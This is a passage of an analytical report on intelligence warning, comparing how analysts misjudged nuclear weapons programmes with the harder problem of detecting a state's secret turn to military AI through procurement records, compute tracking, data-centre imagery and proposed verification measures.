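Schneider's explanation of the false alarms is more useful to a warning service than his count. Analysts used good evidence of what a government wanted when they had it, and did fairly well. Without it, they relied on the reactors and laboratories they could see, and treated growing capability as a sign of growing desire for nuclear weapons.

The agencies reached the same conclusion about their own work. In 1985 the National Intelligence Council, which approves national intelligence estimates, reviewed why recent ones had overestimated proliferation so badly. It found that analysts had predicted the date of a country's first bomb by extrapolating in a straight line from its recent technical progress. This made proliferation seem a "technological inevitability", as though a state with the ingredients for a bomb would eventually have to build one.

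In 1974, for example, analysts had no reliable information about Taiwan's plans but wrote that it would probably build a bomb by the mid-1980s. In 1982 they judged that an Argentine facility had no practical use except making nuclear explosives, but by Schneider's account Argentina never sought any. Hedging states will keep setting off alarms like these because they deliberately keep their capability high for decades.

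Analysts can also make the opposite error. If they learn that capability proves nothing, they may start ignoring it and miss a hedging state that does turn to nuclear weapons.

### Does a large civilian programme make it harder?

Bollfrass found that intelligence services judged larger and more complex nuclear programmes less accurately. They were more likely to mischaracterise programmes that produced nuclear energy, and collecting more information about big programmes did not make up for the difficulty of judging them. If this holds generally, outsiders have the poorest understanding of the states with the most to divert.

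Miller's regressions lean weakly the other way but are inconclusive. Miller counted a country as having a nuclear energy programme if it had a power reactor running or under construction. Statements about such countries were about 10 percentage points more likely to be correct than statements about others, after adjusting for alliances, type of government and other factors. But the margin of error puts the difference anywhere from about zero to 20 points. When Miller compared each country only with itself over time, the estimate hardly changed but the margin of error more than doubled. Among the priority targets, statements about countries with nuclear energy programmes were about 11 points less likely to be correct, which could also be chance.

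Miller and Bollfrass also measured different things. Miller asked whether analysts had read a government's intentions correctly. A country that builds power stations has to explain itself to voters, suppliers and foreign partners, which may make its intentions easier to read. Bollfrass looked at assessments of whole programmes, including their technical progress, and a big programme gives analysts more to get wrong. Miller's data also end in 1966, when nuclear power was young and few countries had much of it.

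A cautious service should plan as if Bollfrass is right. His evidence covers more of the period in which large civilian programmes existed, and wrongly assuming that a big programme is easy to interpret would be the more dangerous mistake. But his article does not give the size of the effect, so it is a reason to be less confident about detection without showing how much less.

He found that stricter international inspection of civilian plants went with better estimates, even where inspectors only checked the accounts of open facilities, because their presence made secret work harder to hide. Diplomatic commitments also helped, mostly because analysts could see which restrictions a government refused to accept, as when India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Heavy reliance on imports went with worse estimates, which is surprising, since foreign purchases ought to be easy to trace.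 British and American intelligence had watched Abdul Qadeer Khan's purchases from early on and still underestimated Pakistan's progress.

### What an alarm is worth

None of these scores measures how likely a warning is to be true, which is what a minister would ask on receiving one. That likelihood depends on how often the service detects a turn, how often it raises an alarm when there is no turn, and how likely a turn was to begin with.

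When turns to nuclear weapons are rare, most warnings can be false even if an intelligence service detects most of the turns. Suppose, using invented figures, that a certain kind of hedging state has a 2 per cent chance of turning to weapons in any year. Suppose also that the service detects 80 per cent of turns and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Over 1,000 such years there would be 20 turns, and the service would catch 16 of them. It would also raise 98 false alarms in the 980 years without a turn. Of its 114 alarms, 16 would be right, or 14 per cent.

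So a fairly good service would be wrong six times out of seven when it sounded the alarm. The alarm would still be useful, because it would raise the estimated chance of a turn from 2 per cent to 14. That is high enough to justify ordering more photographs, sending an ambassador with questions and drawing up a plan, but not imposing sanctions.

A large civilian nuclear programme could make alarms less reliable, because more innocent activity would look suspicious. If the false alarm rate doubled to 20 per cent and nothing else changed, the chance that an alarm was right would be only about 7.5 per cent.

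### What silence is worth

Now suppose a party that has promised nuclear weapons wins an election in the state. The analyst raises the estimated chance of a turn within the year to 20 per cent. The service looks for signs of one and raises no alarm.

If it still detects 80 per cent of turns, the absence of a warning is reassuring. Out of 1,000 such cases, 200 would be turns, and it would miss 40 of them. It would correctly give no warning in 720 of the other 800. Of the 760 cases without a warning, 40 would therefore be turns, or about 5 per cent.

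But if the state had learned what the satellites look for, and the service now detected only 30 per cent of turns, it would miss 140 of the 200. The service would be silent in 860 cases, and in 140 of them, or about 16 per cent, the state would have turned. The analyst would still see no warning, but a turn would be three times as likely as before, and even slightly more likely than after an alarm in an ordinary year.

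An analyst who still assumes the 80 per cent rate will report a 5 per cent chance when the right answer is 16 per cent. The State Department's intelligence bureau had in effect warned against this mistake in January 1972, that of taking a lack of signs to mean that nothing is happening. India's 1998 nuclear tests at Pokhran fit the pattern, though nobody knows the true rates for that case.

An analyst will rarely know whether the concealment works. If the service seems equally likely to detect 80 per cent or 30 per cent of turns, the average is 55 per cent, and the chance of a turn when there has been no warning is about 11 per cent. That is a better estimate than the 5 per cent that comes from assuming 80 per cent detection, and to reach it the analyst only has to ask whether the other side might have learned something.

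Checking again helps only if the second check could find what the first one missed. Suppose the estimated chance of a turn is 20 per cent, and each check has a 30 per cent chance of catching a turn and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. Four independent checks that find nothing would lower the estimate to about 8 per cent. If the same camouflage defeats all four, the last three add nothing and the estimate stays at 16 per cent, where the first check left it. The repeat visits to Dimona added nothing for this reason.

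### Where to set it

The less evidence an intelligence service demands before it warns, the more turns to nuclear weapons it will catch and the more false alarms it will raise. The table uses the same invented figures as before. Its last row shows results at the ordinary setting after the state has learned to hide its work.

| Setting | Turns detected | Quiet years with a false alarm | Chance of a turn after an alarm, if it was 2% before | Chance of a turn after silence, if it was 20% before |
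|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 30% | 6% | 2% |
| Ordinary | 80% | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| Strict | 50% | 2% | 34% | 11% |
| Ordinary, beaten by concealment | 30% | 10% | 6% | 16% |

The best row depends on what people will do with the warning. Over 1,000 ordinary years, the sensitive setting would catch 19 of 20 turns but raise 294 false alarms. That many false alarms would be acceptable if each led only to an afternoon's work for a photographic interpreter, but disastrous if each led to a confrontation. The strict setting would catch only half the turns, but its warnings would be reliable enough to justify alerting a minister at once.

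False alarms have occasionally done some good. After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, warned President Lyndon Johnson that if India and Japan built bombs, others would surely follow. The intelligence agencies were much less worried and turned out to be closer to the truth. But the committee's warning helped to persuade Johnson to seek the agreement that became the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After India's test in 1974, similar fears that up to ten more states might follow led the United States to organise the main nuclear exporters into a group that agreed common rules.

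Exaggerated warnings can do harm, though those two alarms led to treaties and export rules that are worth having even if the danger is smaller than people think. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that Montgomery told the University of Chicago's magazine that habitually overestimating nuclear threats was dangerous because it could lead to rash decisions, and that Montgomery's main example was Iraq.

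### Iraq and the last mistake

US intelligence badly misjudged Iraq's nuclear programme twice in about a decade, first underestimating it and then overestimating it. After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors found that Iraq had been secretly working on several ways of enriching uranium and had got much further than American intelligence had believed. The inspectors dismantled the programme and later left the country. In October 2002, US intelligence concluded that Iraq was rebuilding it. The United States invaded the following March and found no such programme.

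Events in 1991 showed that Iraq could hide a large programme, so analysts had good reason to give a lack of evidence from Iraq less weight than they had before. In the invented example, that lesson raises the answer from 5 per cent to 16, but it can't raise it to 90. If an intelligence service goes on to treat missing evidence as proof of good concealment, nothing it finds can change its judgment.

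According to Bakich's (2019) *Article Review 119*, Cullen Nutt argues that an agency that has recently missed a weapons programme will judge the next case urgently, chase far-fetched leads and accept less proof. He expects an agency to demand an airtight case if it has recently raised a false alarm. In his account, a failure has these effects only if both the agency and the political leaders it serves regard it as a serious lapse.

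Nutt examines how American and Israeli intelligence saw Libya and Syria. In December 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed with the CIA and its British counterpart to give up a secret nuclear programme built with Khan's help. Israeli intelligence had known nothing about it, and its analysts had thought it outlandish that a single foreign scientist could supply a country with weapons technology. In response to their failure to foresee the attacks of September 2001, the Americans had put more people and money into the subject and tolerated more speculative judgments.

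Israeli and American intelligence switched roles over Syria. Both were watching a mysterious building near the Euphrates and had very similar information about it. The Israelis, embarrassed about Libya, pursued it hard, while the Americans, embarrassed about Iraq, kept to their view that Syria was not seeking nuclear weapons. In 2007 Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, gave the CIA photographs of Syrians and North Koreans working on a reactor inside the building. Even then, American officials said they had only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons programme.

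The phrase "low confidence" was defensible, since a reactor is not a bomb and the analysts had just helped to justify the Iraq war with a mistaken inference. But a secret reactor built with North Korean help has few innocent explanations, so the phrase may have reflected the agency's caution after Iraq more than the strength of the evidence.

The evidence for Nutt's theory covers only two countries and two services, and Bakich finds a case that doesn't fit. The theory predicts that American intelligence, having missed the September 2001 attacks, would be quick to warn of links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Instead it was sceptical, and the pressure to see a connection came from the vice president's office and civilians in the Defense Department. Bakich suspects that different parts of an agency draw different lessons from the same disaster. That seems likely, and it makes the theory less useful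 for predicting how a particular office will behave.

The 2007 American estimate on Iran may show a healthier correction. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (2008), the estimate barely changed the previous assessment of Iran's capabilities but greatly changed that of its intentions, concluding that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003. Nutt thinks the caution that followed Iraq made this judgment more accurate. Bakich objects that analysts may just have been responding to the evidence they had. Either way, they revised their view of Iran's intentions without needing to see a change in its capabilities, as the 1985 reviewers had wanted.

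An intelligence service overcorrects when it moves the alarm to the table's sensitive setting after a miss, or to the strict setting after a false alarm. A failure can justify changing the setting if it shows that the service detects less, or that errors do more harm, than it thought. But Iraq's lack of a nuclear weapons program in 2002 was not evidence about whether Syria had one.

### Too sure

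The calculation also depends on analysts reporting accurate probabilities, and most people in the field overstate theirs. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman (2025) collected more than 63,000 judgments from nearly 1,900 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges. The officials came from more than forty countries in or allied with NATO. Each official was given 30 to 40 statements, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true.

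Statements that the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering "50 per cent" to everything. They could tell likelier statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out that advantage.

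The officials also leaned towards saying yes. Friedman asked half of some groups, for example, how likely it was that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked the other half how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more. The average answers should have added up to 100 per cent but came to 110. Officials who hear only one possibility find reasons for it. Friedman thinks this may have contributed to the error over Iraq. In 2002 Iraq was importing aluminium tubes for conventional rockets. Analysts asked whether the tubes were for centrifuges, when they should have asked what the tubes were for.

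The same advice applies to a test range. Asking "Is India preparing a nuclear test?" encourages a yes. An analyst who asks "What are these people doing?" has to consider an army exercise, a missile trial and routine upkeep as well as a nuclear test. That should reduce false alarms. It may help less with misses, where the problem is that nobody asked a question.

Friedman measured quick answers to survey questions, whereas real estimates go through drafts, arguments and several agencies. Studies of actual forecasts give more mixed results. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were not confident enough. In Miller's data, statements that he coded as certain came true 43 per cent of the time in 1957–58, which is worse than Friedman's officials managed, and 94 per cent of the time in the 1960s. An organisation can evidently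 correct its members' overconfidence, though in this case it took a couple of bad estimates and a good deal of extra reporting.

Some of the correction takes little effort. Friedman had a random selection of officials spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their answers improved noticeably, almost entirely because they became more cautious. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, since each official took the survey only once.

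Knowing the subject also helps. *Long range subjective probability* analysed forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. It found that specialists were better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. It is therefore reasonable to ask people who know a hedging state well for long-range warning about it.

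Friedman advises officials to pull their estimates towards the middle, so that "likely" means something closer to 60 per cent than 90. That works for survey statements, because a good share of them are true, but it would be bad advice for a rare event. An analyst who knows only that there has been one turn in fifty years should start at 2 per cent a year, and an overconfident analyst should move back towards 2 per cent, not towards 50.

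## What a sudden turn to military AI would leave to see

A nuclear weapons programme has a natural threshold, which even Israel, with no announced test, crossed within a few weeks in 1967. Military AI has no such threshold, and the major powers already use it, so asking whether a rival has it makes little sense. A government that wants a warning has to decide which further change it is worried about, because some changes would leave plenty of evidence and others almost none.

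### Civilian models in military hands

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has been seeking commercial language models since at least October 2024. That month it issued a procurement notice for models from Zhipu, a leading Beijing developer, to run on a military office network, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a news agency's account of a US congressional investigation. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that would work with two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In May it asked for comments on a project to run four families on an internal network with no internet connection. In a July notice it specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, where the model was to support "intelligent attack".

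These notices record what the PLA wanted to buy. The congressional committees did not identify a live operation in which it had used DeepSeek. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) drew on thousands of procurement documents from three years and still could not say how widely the PLA has adopted AI.

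Research papers are better evidence of work actually done. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one paper, researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise military source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. OpenAI was probably the only outsider that could have noticed this at the time. In another paper, researchers at a PLA university shrank an image-processing model so that drones could keep analysing live video after losing contact with their operators.

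American companies have supplied their own armed forces more openly. Google's work on Project Maven, which used image recognition to analyse drone footage, became public in March 2018. The company let the contract lapse after thousands of employees objected. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its published rules in January 2024. By July 2025 the Defense Department had announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A foreign analyst could have followed all of this in the newspapers, but official announcements cover only what the department chooses to publish, so an analyst could learn as little about secret work from them as from the Chinese notices.

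In both countries, many offices have adopted civilian AI for many purposes over several years, so nobody could identify any one date in this record as the turn.

### Three definitions of the turn

DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) of many of their models, so the PLA, like anyone else, can download such a model on the day of its release without asking the developer. A sudden turn to military AI could be defined as the moment when a civilian developer hands its best model to the military, but in China that would be an ordinary event.

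The definition works better for models that a developer does not release to the public. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), one of the two committees behind the congressional investigation, mentions Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release. A government that took such a model for its forces alone would gain something its rivals could not download. But the transfer might consist of a copied file or a few new user accounts, and outsiders would probably learn of it only from an informant.

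A turn could instead mean moving a large share of the country's compute to secret military work. Compute is the processing power AI needs, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. Analysts usually measure it in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2022. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for China's smuggled chips at the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. That implies a total of about 2 million. Moving a tenth of the total would divert 200,000 H100-equivalents, about two and a half times the capacity of Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

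Taking that much away from civilian users would be hard to hide. Developers might delay new models, the price of renting chips might rise, and companies might complain. A government could avoid the shortage by building new data centres for the military, but the construction would be visible. None of these signs would reveal what the chips were being used for. The size of the share is also arbitrary, and a small programme could matter more than a large one.

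Finally, a turn could mean doing work that an agreement forbids. This definition is clear, and an agreement can also create evidence, because inspectors can check what states have declared about their data centres. But no treaty yet limits how much compute may go into a military model.

A clear rule might also cover the wrong systems. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider limiting advanced models specialised for military purposes. They suggest that negotiators could define this limit by restricting training data, such as data about weapons, but add that small-scale AI may often be enough for a narrow military task. A state could then follow a rule about large models while doing most of what the other side feared.

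The most useful definition of the turn is a government's decision to give secret military work priority access to its developers' best models, or to a large share of its compute, together with the work of carrying out that decision. This excludes routine purchases of chatbots for military offices. Outsiders have a reasonable chance of seeing compute shifted to this work, but a poor chance of seeing a model handed over. If an agreement exists, they can also look for breaches, to the extent that its inspectors have access.

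### Training, adapting and running a model

A developer trains a large model by feeding it trillions of words or word fragments and adjusting its weights, often billions of them, until the model predicts the text well. Most of a model's general ability comes from this process, which for the most advanced models occupies thousands of chips for months.

To adapt a model, its new owner starts from finished weights and changes them slightly, using examples of the intended job. In a related method, distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model lacks some of the larger one's range but can run on much weaker hardware.

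Running a model means using it to produce answers. A small model can run on a laptop and a large one needs several chips, but a military that wanted to run thousands of copies at once would need thousands of chips.

Adapting an existing model can take little compute. McFaul and Bresnick report that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100 chips for research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with two published models, the larger of which has about 70 billion weights. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each fragment of text, and an H100 in practice performs about 400 trillion operations a second. Adapting the larger model with 100 million fragments, a generous collection of specialised documents, would therefore take the sixteen chips just under two hours. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion fragments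 would take them about 31 years.

The civilian developer has already done the expensive part. The House Homeland Security Committee similarly says that a few thousand dollars of compute is enough to strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest published model. Sixteen chips use about as much electricity as 18 American homes. They fit in a couple of cabinets in an existing computer room, so there would be no building work to photograph.

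Adapting an AI model cheaply does not guarantee a useful weapon. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Cheung and Lau (2025) found that some Chinese defence researchers had reported a compact DeepSeek model occasionally giving unstable or high-risk tactical advice, including assigning targets too aggressively. Others complained that tests had used too few samples to support firm conclusions. A military that took these doubts seriously would spend months or years on trials, and trials with real drones and ships are easier to observe than a program running in a computer room.

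### Plutonium and chips compared

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that governments track AI chips about as seriously as they track nuclear materials. There are good reasons for this, since chips are physical, AI needs them, and fewer than twenty plants in the world make the most advanced ones. But the comparison between chips and plutonium gets weaker at almost every later step.

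| | Nuclear weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | About 8 kilograms of plutonium for a first bomb | Thousands of chips to train an advanced model, perhaps a few to adapt one |
| Large sites | A few reactors and reprocessing plants | Tens of thousands of data centres, most of them without AI chips |
| Specialist people | Experts in explosives, metallurgy and weapon design, with few civilian equivalents | Mostly the same engineers who build civilian products |
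| From decision to use | Weeks to years, depending on what is ready | Hours of computing to adapt a model, then as much testing as the military thinks it needs |
| Final test | An explosion that instruments abroad can record | None that outsiders could be sure of detecting |

The most important difference from the nuclear case is that chips are reusable. If a state puts 8 kilograms of plutonium into a bomb, an inspector who weighs the stock will find it missing. But the same chips can be used by a bank in the morning and an air force in the afternoon, and an inspector who counts them that evening will find them all there. Counting chips therefore shows how much military work a state could do, much as India's reactors showed how much plutonium it could make. Finding out what the chips were used for requires a record of the work itself.

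Chips are also harder to recognise than plutonium, because from a distance they look much like other computers. There are also many of them. Baker and colleagues cite an industry estimate that put Nvidia's H100 shipments at 1.5 to 2 million in 2024 alone.

The lack of a final test matters as much for learning from mistakes as for warning. Jeremiah's team could work backwards from a known test date, but if a state moved its best models into secret military use, outsiders might never learn when. Intelligence estimates could then be wrong for years without a post-mortem, as American estimates about the plutonium plant at Dimona were.

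A turn to military AI may in one respect be easier to detect than a turn to nuclear weapons. A nuclear hedger can leave its weapon parts unused in a vault, whereas AI is useful to a military only while it is running. Heavy use would take compute every day, and its results might eventually appear in better cyberattacks or faster targeting. Baker and colleagues list such military effects among the signs of a violation that open sources might reveal. They warn, though, that the effects might not become evident until after the harm, and that it could be hard to tell quickly whether a military advance came from forbidden AI or ordinary work.

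### Buildings and chips

Outsiders can learn a lot about a data centre from above. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group's researchers look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: large cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the building can shed, then use that to estimate how much power its computers use and roughly how many chips are inside. They check their estimates against building permits and company statements. The group expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time.

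The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* says the site has 170 megawatts of computing power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, and projects that it will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. In an image from August 2026, coloured smears over some of the cooling fans showed that they were turning, which Epoch AI took as evidence that one of the newer buildings was operating.

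A new data centre is as poor an indicator of a turn to military AI as a new reactor is of a turn to nuclear weapons. Such an image doesn't show whether the data centre's customer is a shopping site or an army. Epoch's researchers say they sometimes don't know who uses even a well-studied American data centre, because the rental contracts are often secret. If Huawei gave half of Horinger to the PLA, the cooling fans would still run at the same speed.

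A data centre inside a military base would be stronger evidence. So would one much bigger than its supposed customers could need, which is why American analysts became suspicious of South Africa's enrichment plant. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An analyst who noticed the ground being cleared might have a year or more of strategic warning, if the state was building the site for military AI.

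On 3 December 2026 the group estimated that its database held 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, though it thought the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent. It has concentrated on the United States and on large, recent sites. Its researchers usually learn of a site from the press or the company before they look for it in images, and a secret site would not be announced. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that the published method does not explain in detail how to read the images, which makes the work harder to repeat. Government agencies have sharper images and more analysts, but those analysts would have to be assigned to the search.

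Trade records provide a separate estimate of how many chips a country has. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but it could also arise because customs offices classify goods differently or make mistakes.

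The resulting totals are very rough. The group's estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The 1.3 million gap between those figures is enough for about 260 clusters of 5,000 chips each. Nuclear inspectors would not tolerate a comparable uncertainty about plutonium. China also makes its own chips, which need not cross a border. Estimates like these can show whether a country has enough compute for a large military programme, but not whether some of it has gone missing.

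When compute is rented, the owner of the chips knows who is paying. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, a modest amount equal to about 1,140 processor cores running for a year, and required the supplier to offer Nvidia chips as well. The request went through an intermediary, which McFaul and Bresnick take as a sign of how many routes military users will try. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses compute unless it makes providers identify their customers, as banks have to. Such a rule would produce better evidence than any satellite, but only about chips whose owners are subject to American law. Analysts would also learn little about the work from the name on an account, particularly if the customer is an ordinary software company with one military client.

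### Notices, people and papers

Procurement notices come closest to stating what a system is for. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a system based on DeepSeek that could translate, analyse flight paths and compare images, which a photograph of a building could not have shown. The notices also show who does the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 AI-related contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. It found that state-owned companies and research institutions with old military ties dominated the list of top winners, but that newer suppliers, most of them founded after 2010, won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups.

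Cheung and Lau report that private companies won most of the contracts to build tools on DeepSeek. The two findings are consistent if established suppliers still get most of the repeat business while smaller firms adopt new models faster. An analyst who tracked only known arms companies would therefore miss many of the organisations that bring civilian AI into the PLA.

The notices should be interpreted cautiously. Cheung and Lau counted dozens that named DeepSeek in six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices of all kinds every day. If "dozens" means 50, that is about one notice in 90,000. Reuters, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen. The PLA also chose to publish these notices, so they cover purchases it doesn't mind foreigners reading about, and a secret programme would presumably buy in some other way.

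Changes in the pattern of procurement notices might be more informative than any single notice. If requests for a certain kind of system rose for two years and then stopped, the PLA might have lost interest, found what it wanted or moved the work out of public view. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* recommends sustained monitoring of open sources, partly to detect shifts in priorities and early signs of deployment. That seems right, because analysts would notice that requests had stopped only if they were already tracking them.

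Staffing has provided good clues to nuclear programmes, such as the surplus trainees Henry Gomberg noticed in Israel and the missing experimenters at Trombay. The closest AI equivalent in the public record is the congressional committees' report that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company.

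They gave no account of what the visitors discussed, and the PLA had been asking for Zhipu's models since 2024, so the visitors may just have been customers. If an analyst puts the chance of a turn at 5 per cent and thinks such visits are twice as likely during a turn as at other times, the visits would raise the estimate to just under 10 per cent. It would be stronger evidence if a developer's best engineers left their jobs together and stopped appearing at conferences, but nobody has documented such a case in AI.

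A halt in publication can also be a sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and he correctly concluded that the two governments were trying to build a bomb. Canada grew more worried about India when Indian statistics on plutonium production disappeared around 1970.

AI developers have commercial reasons to keep quiet, which makes their silence a much weaker sign of military work. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and the compute used to train it, citing competition as well as safety. Chinese developers have been more open, so a sudden end to their publications would stand out more, but it still might not have a military purpose. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models,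 which a government might do to protect an industry, to bargain with Washington or to keep an advantage for its armed forces.

A narrower test is whether researchers linked to the PLA stop publishing on a particular military use of AI. So far they have published freely on distilling models for drones, ships and cyber operations, in papers that AsiaOne describes. If papers on one of those subjects stopped while the same authors kept publishing on others, commercial secrecy would be a poor explanation, because military universities don't sell chatbots. The public evidence so far shows no such halt.

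### What inspectors and sensors could add

The two most detailed studies of how a government might check on another country's AI both assume that the countries have an agreement. They mostly cover what inspectors could establish with access, so their findings are an upper limit on what an intelligence service could do without that access.

Scher and Thiergart are fairly confident that governments could track where AI chips are. Inspectors could begin almost immediately by visiting declared data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, if the host country let them in. Chips that securely report their own location are at least two years away. Scher and Thiergart are much less confident about finding undeclared data centres. They think outsiders might detect a site with more than 50,000 AI chips. They consider a site with 5,000 too small to stand out, since it would use about 6 megawatts,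 as much as 5,500 American homes. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so the size of any single site matters less than it did.

They consider it even harder to establish that known chips have not been used to train a large model. Inspectors would need to compare a log of each site's work with some independent record, for instance by repeating parts of the work on computers that both sides trust. Any limit would also become less effective over time because, by their figures, better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds every year. A model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Monitoring only very large projects would therefore miss more of the important ones over time.

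Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, at least about the longer term. They describe six "layers" of evidence, each of which could in principle confirm on its own that a state was keeping to the rules, and they think states could eventually combine them. They limit this claim to work that uses thousands of advanced chips over several months.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main doubt | Small-scale use of an advanced model |
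|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Records made by the chips themselves | Inspectors may not trust the maker, and many chips may need replacing | Might cover it |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The best versions need new hardware | Might cover it |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether energy use matches the declared work | Several technical problems remain unsolved | Unlikely |
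| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who choose to report a violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Unlikely |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers | Depends on how well people lie | Unlikely |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Nobody knows how effective it would be | Unlikely |

The last column is the most relevant to a hedging state. A government that trained a new military model from scratch might well fall within the scope of all six layers. Only the two most technically demanding layers offer any prospect of covering work on the scale of the laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s, which would fall far outside the scope of the other four. Both would need equipment in or next to the other state's chips.

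Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open sources as supplements to the six, because each is either too limited to settle any of the main questions or clearly possible to defeat. A civilian data centre can start doing military work without any visible alteration, unlike an underground nuclear test, which at least needs a shaft.

The authors also point out that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 per cent of forbidden work in declared data centres but only 30 per cent elsewhere. A state that knew this would do the work elsewhere, where its chance of being caught would be about 30 per cent.

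Neither study measures a detection rate. Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, and Scher and Thiergart offer rough estimates of feasibility. Many of the technologies don't exist yet, and nobody has tested them against a government determined to cheat. Analysts therefore have no basis for applying a figure such as "80 per cent" from nuclear monitoring to military AI.

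National intelligence is the layer most clearly open to a government with no agreement to rely on. It depends heavily on people with inside knowledge, and developing advanced AI still takes many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, not counting most of the staff who build and maintain data centres. A secret project the size of Gemini would have many potential informants, but a team adapting a finished model could be as small as the circle that knew of Vajpayee's decision to test. Baker and colleagues expect large projects to need fewer people too, as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

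## Running a watch on a state with a large civilian AI sector

A quiet turn to military AI may leave very little evidence, and an intelligence service can't change that. But the reviewers of the nuclear surprises mostly blamed the way the agencies worked, and a service can fix its own methods before it has any informants inside a foreign AI company.

### Who should watch, and when to start

A government should first make one office responsible for judging whether a given state has turned to military AI. Before India's 1974 nuclear test, each American office left that judgment about India to the "other guy". The risk that no one will make the judgment is greater with AI because the evidence is more scattered. The customs service has trade figures, a standards institute tests foreign models, cloud companies know who rents their chips, and the intelligence agencies run spies. None is likely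 to have enough evidence on its own to raise the alarm.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar division within a possible American government project to build very advanced AI. The division would track rivals' progress and plan for a crisis. Putting the office inside such a project seems a mistake, because the project would have a stronger case for funding whenever a rival seemed close behind. Keeping the office apart from anyone who builds or buys military AI would be safer.

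Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Such a system is worth having, but it would not have helped before India's tests of May 1998, because nobody had a warning to send.

The office should raise a country's priority when its politics change, without waiting for physical signs. In 1998 American agencies had seven weeks between Vajpayee's taking office and the tests, but they never put their imagery analysts on alert. This step is especially useful for AI because adapting a finished model takes only hours of computing, so a political change may be the only sign that comes months ahead. An election is an easy trigger to set in advance. In a one-party state the office would need other triggers,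 such as a new military leadership or the loss of an ally's protection.

Public pledges should count as evidence, as the BJP's manifesto should have in 1998. They are better evidence of what a government wants than of what it can do. Alex Bollfrass points out in Good Authority that Pakistan and North Korea were open about wanting nuclear weapons, and that American intelligence still underestimated both.

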